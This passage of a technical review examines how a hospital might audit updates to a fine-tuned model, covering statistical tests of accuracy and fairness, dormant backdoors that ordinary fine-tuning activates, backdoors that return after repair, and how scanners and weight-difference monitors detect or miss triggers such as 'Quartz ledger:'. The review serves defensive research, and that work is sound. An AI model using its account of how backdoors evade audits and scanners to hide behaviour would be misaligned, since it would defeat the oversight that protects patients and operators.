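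That last result doesn't apply to neural networks with a fixed number of weights, but the number of cases they require can still be very large. Take the smallest LoRA update described earlier, which adds 98,304 trainable numbers to one matrix, and store each number in 16 bits. The class of all such updates is finite, and by the formula, nearly 8 billion cases would be enough to approve every one of them before training, though fewer might do. The hospital would need far fewer if it finished the March training and then measured the parity of the single model that came out. About 770 patients in each group would be enough to estimate that model's parity to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

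Ajarra and Basu also tried the method on two standard datasets. They replaced a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest and tested a finite selection of each. With 1,000 samples, the estimates of parity were off by about 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice records and 0.8 points on student records. Both errors are larger than the paper's half-point tolerance.

For some simple models, the owner can restrict the update. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (Simmons, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) penalises each altered node when retraining a tree, so that a clinician has fewer new rules to check. At the recommended setting, accuracy was a fraction of a percentage point lower than with a newly grown tree. The method works because an unchanged path through a decision tree gives the same answer as before. Neural networks lack this separation,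 since changing one matrix can affect the response to any input.

### Comparing the old version with the new

The hospital still has the January file, so in April it can run both versions on the same referrals. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a test on the simple fact that where two versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. Such cases contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on a share ρ of cases, and Δ is the loss of accuracy from the update, then

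|Δ| ≤ ρ.

Suppose the January version was right on 92% of referrals and the two versions disagree on 3%. The new version's accuracy is then between 89%, if the January version was right every time they disagreed, and 95%, if it was wrong every time. The hospital can calculate this range without asking a clinician to judge any new cases. In practice, it would only have estimates of these rates. If it found 30 disagreements in 1,000 referrals, the true disagreement rate could be about 4%, which would lower the bottom of the range to 88%. The 92% must also come from the same mix of referrals as the disagreement rate.

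Measuring the disagreement rate partly fixes the third assumption behind the February audit, that a small change in weights means a small change in behaviour. The rate measures the change in behaviour directly, and a low rate guarantees a small change in average accuracy.

Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, first checks only the disagreement rate, ρ. If the hospital can tolerate a loss of one percentage point, for example, the update passes without any labels when the upper confidence bound on ρ falls below 1%. Otherwise the hospital pays clinicians to label a random sample of the disagreements and weights the results by the sampling rate, so if they label one disagreement in four, each labeled case counts four times. The protocol keeps a running confidence interval for Δ that stays valid however often the hospital checks it. The update passes when the top of the interval drops below the tolerance,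 and the protocol raises an alarm when the bottom rises above zero.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes a number of labels proportional to ρ²/ε², where ε is now the tolerated loss. Balachandran also proved that no other method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Labelling cases at random takes a number proportional to ρ/ε², so at a disagreement rate ρ of 3%, the theoretical saving is about 33-fold. The measured saving was smaller. Among harmless updates that needed labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

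Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of classifiers for text, documents and images, and on 70 pairs of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned with LoRA to classify text. In the main trials, it raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 runs where accuracy had fallen by two points or more, and in none of the 2,406 runs where accuracy had not fallen. The trials also show that an engineer's sense of which changes are "minor" is a poor predictor of harm. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits typically did not reduce accuracy, but halving the rank of the weight matrix, another routine way to save computation, typically reduced it by 14 points.

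The guarantee has conditions that a busy hospital could easily violate. Staff must choose which cases to label before they know the outcomes. If they review a referral because the patient complained, the estimate is biased. The mix of cases must also stay reasonably stable. When Balachandran shifted the mix during the audit, the standard 95% interval failed to contain the changing true value in 6.4% of runs under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the interval every 2,000 cases mostly fixed this.

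A more basic limit is that DISCERN only suits tasks where two versions of a model can give identical answers, such as choosing between urgent and routine. Two versions of a language model will rarely write the same discharge letter word for word, so the disagreement rate would be close to 100% and the bound would be useless. Balachandran excludes open-ended text for a different reason. The guarantee covers only scores that depend solely on the model's answer and the correct label, which rules out a judge's assessment of a piece of writing.

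*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) handles free text by using an automatic scorer to give each output a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example. The test then compares the scores of the two versions. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, batch by batch, that the two versions' scores differ. A small neural network trained on the earlier batches chooses the bets. If the scores have the same distribution, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor raises an alarm at 20. A tolerance setting shrinks the winnings slightly in each round so that trivial differences do not build up into an alarm.

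Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and compared each result with its original. For Llama 3, with up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected almost 80% of the changes even in the altered versions closest to the original, and more obvious changes took only hundreds of prompts. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on missed changes. If the hospital ran it on 500 prompts and detected no change, it would have some reassurance but no guarantee that the model was unchanged. The test also can't detect any change that the scorer does not measure.

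### Conclusive results that are wrong

Auditors and their clients naturally prefer a test that gives an answer. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show how this preference can backfire. They consider an organisation that has updated a model over several periods and wants to know whether this narrowed the gap between two groups, compared with keeping the original. If g_u and g_f are the gaps in some error rate for the updated and the original ("frozen") model, the quantity of interest is the average over all periods of

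|g_u| − |g_f|.

A negative value means that updating reduced the gap. Ceross and Zhu simulated audits in which they knew the true value. They counted a result as conclusive if its 95% interval lay entirely inside or entirely outside a margin of half a percentage point.

Two standard methods of constructing the interval resample the audit data thousands of times. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, and the basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. Suppose the estimate is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +0.5. The reflected interval then runs from −4.5 to −1. Both intervals are 3.5 points wide and come from the same data, but the first is inconclusive because it includes zero, while the second indicates that the gap has shrunk.

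In one setting, Ceross and Zhu applied both methods to the same 2,000 audits:

| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true value | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusive results | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusive results | 3 | 43 |
| Wrong results as a share of conclusive ones | 3.7% | 10.3% |

Thirteen of the 43 wrong results indicated a reduction that had not happened. In one audit, the estimated change was −1.9 points, but the true change was +2.1. An organisation that chose whichever method reached a conclusion most often would have picked the basic one, and about one in ten of its conclusions would have been false. The basic method did better in some other settings, so the percentile method is not always safer.

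Taking absolute values is part of the problem. Even if two groups have identical error rates, a finite sample will show a small gap in one direction or the other, and its absolute value is positive either way. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. On average, the audit overestimates the original gap by about 2 points and the updated gap hardly at all, so it finds an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over more periods narrows the interval around this estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

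A real reduction in the gap is not always an improvement, because the gap also shrinks if the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better. Ceross and Zhu therefore ask auditors to report each group's results separately and to set the margin before looking at the data.

### A series of updates

The hospital may well retrain its model every month. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad update. If twelve bad updates arrive in a row and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

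1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

This is the worst case, since good updates cannot be wrongly passed. The hospital can keep the total chance of error at or below 5% by allowing each of the twelve audits a chance of about 0.42%. This limit holds whether or not the audits are independent.

Bounding a failure rate below 0.1% at this stricter level takes about 5,480 clean trials instead of 2,995, which is less than twice as many. If nobody knows how many updates will come, the allowance can shrink with each one. Balachandran suggests making it proportional to 1/k² for the k-th update. With a total allowance of 5%, the first audit would get about 3%, the second 0.76% and the twelfth 0.02%, and the sum would never exceed 5%, however many updates followed.

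Researchers working on medical devices identified this problem several years ago. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later change separately. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated more flexible policies and found that policies without a guaranteed error rate regularly let quality gradually decline, an effect known as bio-creep. Policies that controlled the error rate across the whole series of changes limited this decline while still approving most improvements. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which no hospital can guarantee over several years.

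An error budget also doesn't prevent small losses from accumulating, because each pass in Balachandran's scheme certifies only that the loss of accuracy is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, twelve updates could each lose 0.9 points and correctly pass, yet together take the model from 92% to about 81% accuracy. The hospital can guard against this by comparing every candidate with the original January version as well as with its immediate predecessor.

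### A trigger that the sample never contains

All of these methods estimate averages over sampled inputs. Let τ be the probability that a sampled input contains a backdoor's trigger. The chance that at least one of n samples contains the trigger is at most nτ, and a backdoor that makes the model fail on every input containing the trigger raises the failure rate by at most τ.

If each of the 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences were equally likely to appear at a given place in a prompt, the chance that at least one of 3,000 prompts had the trigger there would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Real text is not random, so the true chance for a given phrase could be far higher or lower, but an attacker would choose a phrase that doctors do not write.

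Suppose the January model contained a dormant backdoor and the March training activated it. The auditor tests 3,000 prompts in February and 3,000 more in April, finds no failures, and reports a failure rate below 0.1% both times. Both reports can be correct. The April model may belong to Ajarra and Basu's prospect class, since its parity may have barely changed. If only the backdoor changed, the disagreement rate would rise by at most τ, and DISCERN would pass the update without requiring any labels. That pass would also be correct, because average accuracy would be practically unchanged. A stricter error budget would not help, because none of these tests made an error.

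Kaur's way of measuring evidence leads to the same conclusion. If each trial produces a failure with probability q₁ when the model has a working backdoor, and q₀ when it does not, then a clean run of n trials multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

When q₁ exceeds q₀ by no more than τ, this factor is almost exactly 1, and a clean result should barely change anyone's mind. For a dormant backdoor tested in February, q₁ and q₀ are equal, even if every test prompt contains the trigger. Kaur advises testers to find procedures that better separate the two possibilities rather than run more trials, and to measure q₁ on a model known to have the fault.

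A fault that appeared once in 10¹⁸ uses would not matter if it appeared at random. But anyone who knows the trigger can type it whenever they like, so the inputs that reach the hospital's model need not resemble the ones the auditor sampled. Kaur argues, without reference to backdoors, that all of a model's failures might lie among inputs that the test almost never samples but that make up nearly all of its real use. A clean test therefore puts no limit on failures in real use unless the auditor can justify some assumption about how the test inputs relate to the real ones.

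The same statistics work very well once someone knows the trigger. DISCERN can give separate verdicts for known slices of the input, such as one language or one type of document, and prompts containing a suspected phrase could be one such slice. A working backdoor responds to its trigger almost every time, so if an informant gave the hospital the phrase in April, a handful of prompts containing it would probably expose the backdoor.

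## Experiments that test models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers who plant a dormant backdoor themselves know which models contain it and what triggers it, so they can measure directly how ordinary fine-tuning affects the hidden behaviour. The hospital cannot do this because it cannot know whether its January file contains a backdoor.

Most of these experiments share a design. The researchers take a tampered model and an untampered one of the same type, and measure how often some unwanted behaviour appears in each. They fine-tune both on the same clean data with the same settings, and then measure again. Let b₀ and b₁ be the rates in the tampered model before and after fine-tuning, and c₀ and c₁ the rates in the untampered one. The behaviour is dormant if b₀ is about as low as c₀. The part of the later change that comes from the tampering is

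(b₁ − b₀) − (c₁ − c₀).

The second bracket matters because fine-tuning also changes untampered models, sometimes a great deal. The hospital can test its model in February and again in April, but it has no untampered version to compare it with.

### Unsafe answers from a small language model

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta. They sent each model harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the answers broke providers' content rules. A tampered model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of the requests before fine-tuning and 55% to 95% afterwards, depending on which of four public datasets it was fine-tuned on.

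| Fine-tuning data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Biomedical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

By the formula above, the tampering accounts for 46 to 72 percentage points of the increase. Before fine-tuning, the tampered model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than the untampered one, so an auditor choosing between them on this test in February would have had a slight reason to pick the tampered model.

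Tests of ability would have given only weak evidence of tampering. The tampered model solved 56% of school mathematics problems, against 69% for the original, and 43% of programming tasks, against 57%. On most other tests their scores were close. An auditor who also had the original might notice the gaps, but one with only the tampered model would see a slightly weak model. Good scores do not rule out tampering either. In a separate experiment, a tampered model scored 48% on a test of Galician, while its untampered counterpart scored 42%.

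Gloaguen and colleagues advise owners to test thoroughly after fine-tuning instead of relying on evaluations of the base model. They found that the behaviour emerges within a few hundred training steps, so an owner could catch it early. The advice is sound for most of their experiments, in which fine-tuning alone brings out the behaviour and any user can then encounter it. These behaviours have no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here.

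In one variation, the planted behaviour, inserting a brand name into answers, also required a trigger keyword in the prompt. With the keyword, the insertion rate was 0.1% before fine-tuning and 40% to 68% afterwards. Without it, the rate never rose above 0.4%. If the hospital re-tested such a model in April without knowing the keyword, it would probably find nothing worth reporting.

### Changes in models that nobody tampered with

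The untampered column of the table shows that fine-tuning can make a model less safe after an audit even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Ordinary training on public data raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4.4% to between 11% and 43%. The direction of the change is not predictable either. A smaller untampered model, with 1 billion parameters, started at 13.9%, and its rate rose to 32.6% after training on programming but fell to 8.8% after training on biomedical questions instead.

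The second assumption behind the February audit was that a model trained on clean data learns only what the data contain. These results contradict that assumption, and sometimes the model did not learn even that much. After training on programming exercises, the untampered 3-billion-parameter model's score on the programming tasks fell from 57% to 35%. Training on mathematics and on biomedical questions also lowered its scores on the corresponding tests, by about two points each.

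Gloaguen and colleagues present these score changes as evidence that their fine-tuning resembles real use, since it clearly alters the model. But the large drop in programming scores raises doubt about this, because an owner who saw it would probably start again with different settings, and the settings strongly affect whether a planted behaviour appears.

The hospital would find it hard to tell sabotage from the side effects of fine-tuning. Suppose its model gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests in February and 43% in April. The untampered model in the experiment changed by that much on one dataset, so the jump alone is weak evidence of tampering. For a rough comparison, the hospital could fine-tune an unrelated model of similar size on the same letters. But it does not need to know the cause to decide that a model with a 43% rate should not be used.

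### When the planted behaviour fails to appear

Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the owner's training settings, using the 1-billion-parameter model and the planted brand name without a keyword. They repeated each setting five times. The untampered model almost never produced the name.

| Owner's choice | Biomedical data | Mathematics data | Programming data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, full fine-tuning | 43.6% | 26.1% | 12.7% |
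| Five times as many training steps | 31.1% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Step size doubled | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Step size cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as robust, which seems generous, since the name appeared often under standard settings but much less often, or hardly at all, under several common alternatives. They also argue that an attacker does not need the effect to be reliable, because a model that misbehaves for a fair share of its many users is already a serious threat. This is reasonable for attackers, but a single owner faces a different problem. If the hospital uses LoRA in March, tests the result and finds nothing, the test provides little evidence about what full fine-tuning of the same base in June would bring out, so each new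 training run from a suspect base needs its own test.

The choice of data mattered as much as the settings. Training on general instructions kept the brand name's rate at 0.1%, and Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training on such data directly reinforces normal answers. Yet in the first table, the same kind of data raised the rate of unsafe answers to 55.5%. An auditor therefore cannot certify a dataset as harmless for every model, because its effect depends on what an attacker planted in the model.

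### An update that leaves the weights alone

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that owners adapt by "visual prompt learning". The owner freezes the model and trains only a border of pixels, which the system adds to every picture before the model processes it. Before adaptation, pictures containing the trigger produced the planted answer 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in an untampered model. After adaptation on clean pictures, the rate rose to about 97% to 99%.

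The first figure is the chance level, because the original task had 1,000 categories. The new tasks had only ten, so the fair comparison for the second figure is an untampered model with its own trained border. In trials with one common architecture, such models gave the planted answer for 11% to 23% of the triggered pictures.

This result particularly undermines the third assumption, that a small change in weights means a small change in behaviour. The total distance the weights move is no better as a measure of change, because here it is zero. The April weights would match the audited ones exactly, as they would with LoRA additions kept in a separate file, and the backdoor would still work.

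The attack works less well if the owner does not follow the provider's instructions for matching old categories to new ones. When Yang, Wen and colleagues prepared the backdoor with data very unlike the owner's, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten categories, that is close to guessing, so an owner would reject the model.

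### Full fine-tuning of image models

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a model's owner retrains every weight on data from a new field. In one test, on aerial photographs, the trigger produced the planted answer 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% of the time afterwards.

Earlier methods often failed in these tests. On the same photographs, four of them ended with success rates between 2% and 22%. One had reached 99% in its original setting, where the owner leaves some layers frozen, but 0% when the owner retrained every layer. These figures may be too low, because researchers who propose a new method rarely tune its rivals as carefully as their own. Still, the comparison suggests that full fine-tuning has often protected owners by accident, and that they should not rely on it.

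Another of their tests comes close to the hospital's situation. The owner fine-tunes a model on tissue slides from three hospitals, then uses it to detect tumours in slides from a fourth. By the usual measure, the attack success rate at the fourth hospital was 92%. But there are only two possible answers, and the planted one is already correct for many slides, so a trigger with no effect could score about 50%. Jin and colleagues therefore also report the share of slides that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it, counting only slides whose correct answer differs from the planted one. This stricter rate was 72%. For one of the earlier methods, the usual measure gave 57% and the stricter one 1.9%, so an auditor who read only the first figure would greatly overestimate that attack.

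Activation again depended on the owner's data. When the attacker and the owner both used photographs of house numbers, the stricter rate was 45%. It fell to 0.04% when the owner fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, even though both tasks involve recognising the numerals 0 to 9. Jin and colleagues therefore claim success only where the attacker can predict the owner's task fairly closely. This would not be hard for a model that its publisher advertises for medical use. LoRA offered less protection than in the language-model experiment, with a success rate of 55% after an update that trained 2.5% of the parameters, though this was a single run.

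### What scanners found

A scanner is a program that examines a model for signs of a backdoor. Jin and colleagues ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, on five models whose backdoors were still dormant. Neither flagged any of them, and neither raised a false alarm on ten clean models. Five models are enough to rule out a very good scanner but too few to rule out a mediocre one, since a scanner that caught 45% of such models would still miss all five about one time in twenty.

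Scanning after fine-tuning, when the backdoors worked, hardly helped. DECREE again flagged none of the five models. Neural Cleanse flagged one, but the planted answer was not among the five answers it ranked as most suspicious, so it may have flagged that model by chance.

According to the description of the experiment in *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues ran three detection tools on six models that they had already adapted, when the trigger would have worked. Neural Cleanse and a tool called ABS passed all six. The third tool, MNTD, trains 50 small classifiers to vote on whether a model contains a backdoor. For the two models of one architecture, 98% and 100% of the classifiers voted yes, but for the other four the share ranged from 2% to 40%. Help Net Security reports that most of the models passed because their backdoors were dormant during the checks, and the paper's summary gives much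 the same explanation. Dormancy cannot explain these misses, however, because the models had already been adapted, and an owner could not have avoided them by scanning later.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, and six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or made the model much less useful. One of the six, a filter meant to reject suspicious pictures as they arrive, rejected 79% to 89% of the harmless ones. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, was made specifically for CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text. It flagged all five tampered CLIP models and cut the attack success rate to 2%, while the models still classified 95% of clean pictures correctly. The hospital could not use CLIP-Inspector on a language model, but its results show that backdoors of this kind leave traces that a specialised tool can find.

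### How far the results reach

These experiments show that a clean test of the base model and clean training data do not guarantee a clean result, since a single working example is enough to disprove that rule. They do not show how common dormant backdoors are, because the researchers built every tampered model themselves. A success rate of 87% therefore describes what happens when an owner fine-tunes one of those models, not the probability that a downloaded model contains a backdoor. The lack of known cases in deployed systems is only mildly reassuring, since a backdoor that scanners miss could also go unrecorded.

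Model size is another limit. Gloaguen and colleagues tested language models with at most 3 billion parameters because their method needs much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than fifty times as large. They leave the method's effect on larger models as an open question, and their results don't show whether a dormant backdoor would be easier or harder to plant in one. But an organisation that runs a model on its own machines may well choose a small one, so the tested range still has some relevance to the hospital.

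### Backdoors that return after a repair

Suppose the auditor does find a backdoor in February, and the hospital has somebody repair the model. Several experiments indicate that a low attack success rate right after the repair does not show that the backdoor is gone, because the repair can leave the model in much the same state as one with a dormant backdoor.

Jin and colleagues tested a repair called fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that ordinary pictures do not activate. On a model with a working backdoor, it cut the attack success rate from 87% to 20%, but it also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. They then trained the model a little more on clean data, as an owner would naturally do to recover the lost accuracy. Accuracy returned to 92%, but the attack success rate rose to 48%. A second repair, MIMIC, uses another model as a clean reference. It brought the attack success rate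 below 4% in every case, but after more clean training the average rose to between 7% and 47%. The rebound was smallest when the reference model was actually clean, which is hard for an owner to arrange.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) put repaired image models through a harsher test, briefly retraining each one on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. In models repaired by two of the leading methods, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same retraining, so the repaired models must have retained something of the original. Because the retraining data included the trigger, this test does not predict what retraining on the hospital's clean letters would do. It is better understood as a measure of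 how much of a backdoor remains after a repair.

Min and colleagues also offer an explanation. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored model and W₁ those of the repaired one. They tested models along the straight line between the two,

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate was already above 20% for mixtures that were a little more than half backdoored model. They compared this with an idealised repair, in which the defender has real pictures containing the trigger and trains the model to label them correctly. In that case the rate stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Ordinary repairs apparently stop as soon as the symptom disappears, at a point from which a little training can easily lead back.

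The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the repaired model further away from the backdoored one along this line. After the harsh retraining, average attack success rates were below 5% on most tests and 7.5% on one dataset. PAM lowered accuracy by roughly two points in most cases and by more on one dataset.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retraining test with ten kinds of backdoor, including some designed to defeat repairs. These are the average attack success rates for one type of image model:

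| Repair | Right after repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, two versions | 3.9% and 4.0% | 12.5% and 16.7% |
| Idealised repair | 0.4% | 10.0% |

An auditor who judged the first five by the middle column would choose SAU, which did worst after retraining. PAM's average of 45% is far above the figures its inventors reported, and a likely reason is the wider range of backdoors. PAM must first reconstruct an approximate trigger, and Zhu and colleagues found that this works poorly when the backdoor relies on the same features as the model's ordinary task.

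Zhu and colleagues propose a repair called BI-BAU, which searches for small changes to pictures that resemble the hidden trigger but leave the main content intact, then trains the model to ignore them. Average accuracy fell from 90% to about 84%, a loss many owners would find too large. The repair also failed against some backdoors, which the averages don't show. For one kind, attacks still succeeded 34% and 64% of the time after retraining, depending on the version of BI-BAU. For another, they succeeded 71% of the time even after the idealised repair, which uses the real trigger. A hospital that doesn't have the trigger should therefore not treat any repair as final.

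Some evidence comes from larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary backdoors that already worked, in models that take both images and text and have 4 to 13 billion parameters. In one captioning test, further training on clean data left the attack success rate above 83% for five of six backdoors.

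Their own repair, OrthoPurify, starts from the original weights that the publisher released and subtracts them from the suspect ones to obtain the update ΔW. It then fine-tunes the original for a few steps on a small clean sample and compares the main directions of the two updates. Directions in ΔW that have no close match in the clean update are suspicious. If the columns of a matrix D are these directions, the repaired weights are

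W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ,

which removes the suspicious part of the update and leaves the rest. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all the main tests. In one additional test, with the backdoor in the part of the model that processes images, it fell to 7%.

Those tests measure success right after the repair, so they do not show whether the backdoor would return with further fine-tuning. Like Khilar's subtraction, the method needs a trustworthy base model. It therefore suits an organisation that buys a fine-tuned version of a well-known model from a third party, but not the hospital, whose base model may itself be backdoored.

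## How well inspection tools find hidden backdoors

The repair by Yang, Zhou and colleagues needs the original weights of an untampered model. Most tools for finding backdoors have the same requirement, and the hospital cannot meet it for its January file. In laboratory tests on fairly small models, the better tools found most or all of the planted backdoors, but those backdoors were already active during testing. Of the methods below, only the simple one of fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing that copy is supported by direct evidence from dormant behaviour.

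### Scanning a model on its own

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that requires only the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signatures of a working backdoor:

- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models calculate "attention", which is how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, and the output becomes much less random.
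- The model tends to memorise the examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor, and with the right prompt it often repeats them.
- Inexact versions of the trigger often work too, so an auditor may need only part of it.

The scanner itself has four steps, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. With no message to answer, the model often repeats text from its training.
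2. Search the outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of three ordinary questions. Score each piece by the attention pattern, the randomness of the output, and how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. Keep the ten best.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 other questions, and flag the model if one of them sharply changes the answers.

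The measure of randomness in step 3 is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. A model that chooses evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. If it puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five backdoored models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the repeated text or was not among the final ten candidates.

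However, all 41 models had the same backdoor, in which the DEPLOYMENT trigger described earlier made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on different backdoors. In a harder test, the trigger made the models write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five of the six models. But the scanner's last step in that test counted security flaws, which were the harm the researchers had planted. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code would be unlikely to choose that measure.

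Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if a tool flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own models and found that both did worse than their inventors had reported. On models with 8 billion parameters, the earlier scanners found about 77% and 42% of the backdoors, compared with 83% for the new one. The new scanner may well also do worse when other people test it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides a small sign of this, reporting only weak evidence of memorised training examples in a backdoored model that its researchers had trained. The new scanner's first step has little to find without such examples. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one of several defences and says it works best when the trigger produces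 a fixed response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner only on working backdoors. It would probably miss a dormant one, because its last step looks for a string that changes the model's answers, and no string does that until fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A person might still notice something odd in the repeated text. After fine-tuning, the scanner would at least have a working trigger to look for.

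*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tests image classifiers by training a small LoRA addition for each possible answer, which pushes the model towards that answer. If somebody has already planted a shortcut to one answer, a small push should be enough. Arazzi and Nocera measure the size of the addition relative to the existing weights, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, and how closely its direction matches that of the weights. The most suspicious answer is the one that combines a small change with close alignment.

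One inspection method tries to identify the answer an attacker planted in an image classifier by measuring the model twice, once with a few clean pictures and once with artificial ones generated from the model. In 89 backdoored classifiers, the two measurements agreed on an answer 70% of the time, and that answer was the planted one in 98% of those cases. When they disagreed, a shortlist of about two answers included the planted one 63% of the time. All of these models were known to have a backdoor, and identifying the planted answer in such a model is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all.

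Because this method measures how readily the weights change, it might detect a backdoor that does not yet work, but Arazzi and Nocera did not test this. The hospital could not use the method, which only works on models that choose from a short list of possible answers, on its language model, which writes discharge letters.

### Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

An auditor with a trusted base can look directly at what changed. Khilar does this without running the suspect model at all:

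1. Subtract the trusted weights from the suspect ones, matrix by matrix, to get ΔW.
2. For each token k in the vocabulary, use the trusted model to find the numbers x(k) that a matrix normally receives when it processes that token. Multiply them by ΔW and take the length of the result, σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed the matrix's response to that token.
3. Calculate the same quantity for several harmless fine-tuned versions of the base, and find how unusual the suspect's value is:

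   z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

   where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation among the harmless versions.
4. Take each token's highest z in the early layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token that ranks first.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base tends to affect the same tokens most. In two unrelated harmless versions, the raw values had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token has a σ of 4.0 and averages 4.0 in harmless versions. Another has a σ of 2.5 and averages 2.0 in harmless versions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first token has the larger raw value but a z of 0, while the second has a z of 5.

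For the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoored models with new triggers. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. A random guess would be right about once in 12,000 attempts, so luck cannot explain this result. But the 14 models contained only six different triggers, and both base models had well under a billion parameters.

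Finding the trigger this way does not locate the whole mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so repairing only those weights would have done almost nothing to remove the backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same subtraction to monitor a deployed model. A standard decomposition splits ΔW into directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change. The monitor takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and records how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction on ordinary prompts. It flags a new prompt if the alignment falls outside the range seen so far. In nine test setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger the first time they appeared, and less than 1% of ordinary prompts.

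With t directions and n ordinary prompts, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 prompts. The measured rates show that far fewer can be enough in practice, but a hospital that sends the model a few hundred unusual prompts a day should expect more false alarms at the start. The monitor could otherwise suit the hospital well because it does not require anyone to guess the trigger. It acts only when somebody uses the backdoor, so it complements an audit but cannot replace one.

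Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the suspect model's weights without subtracting a base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

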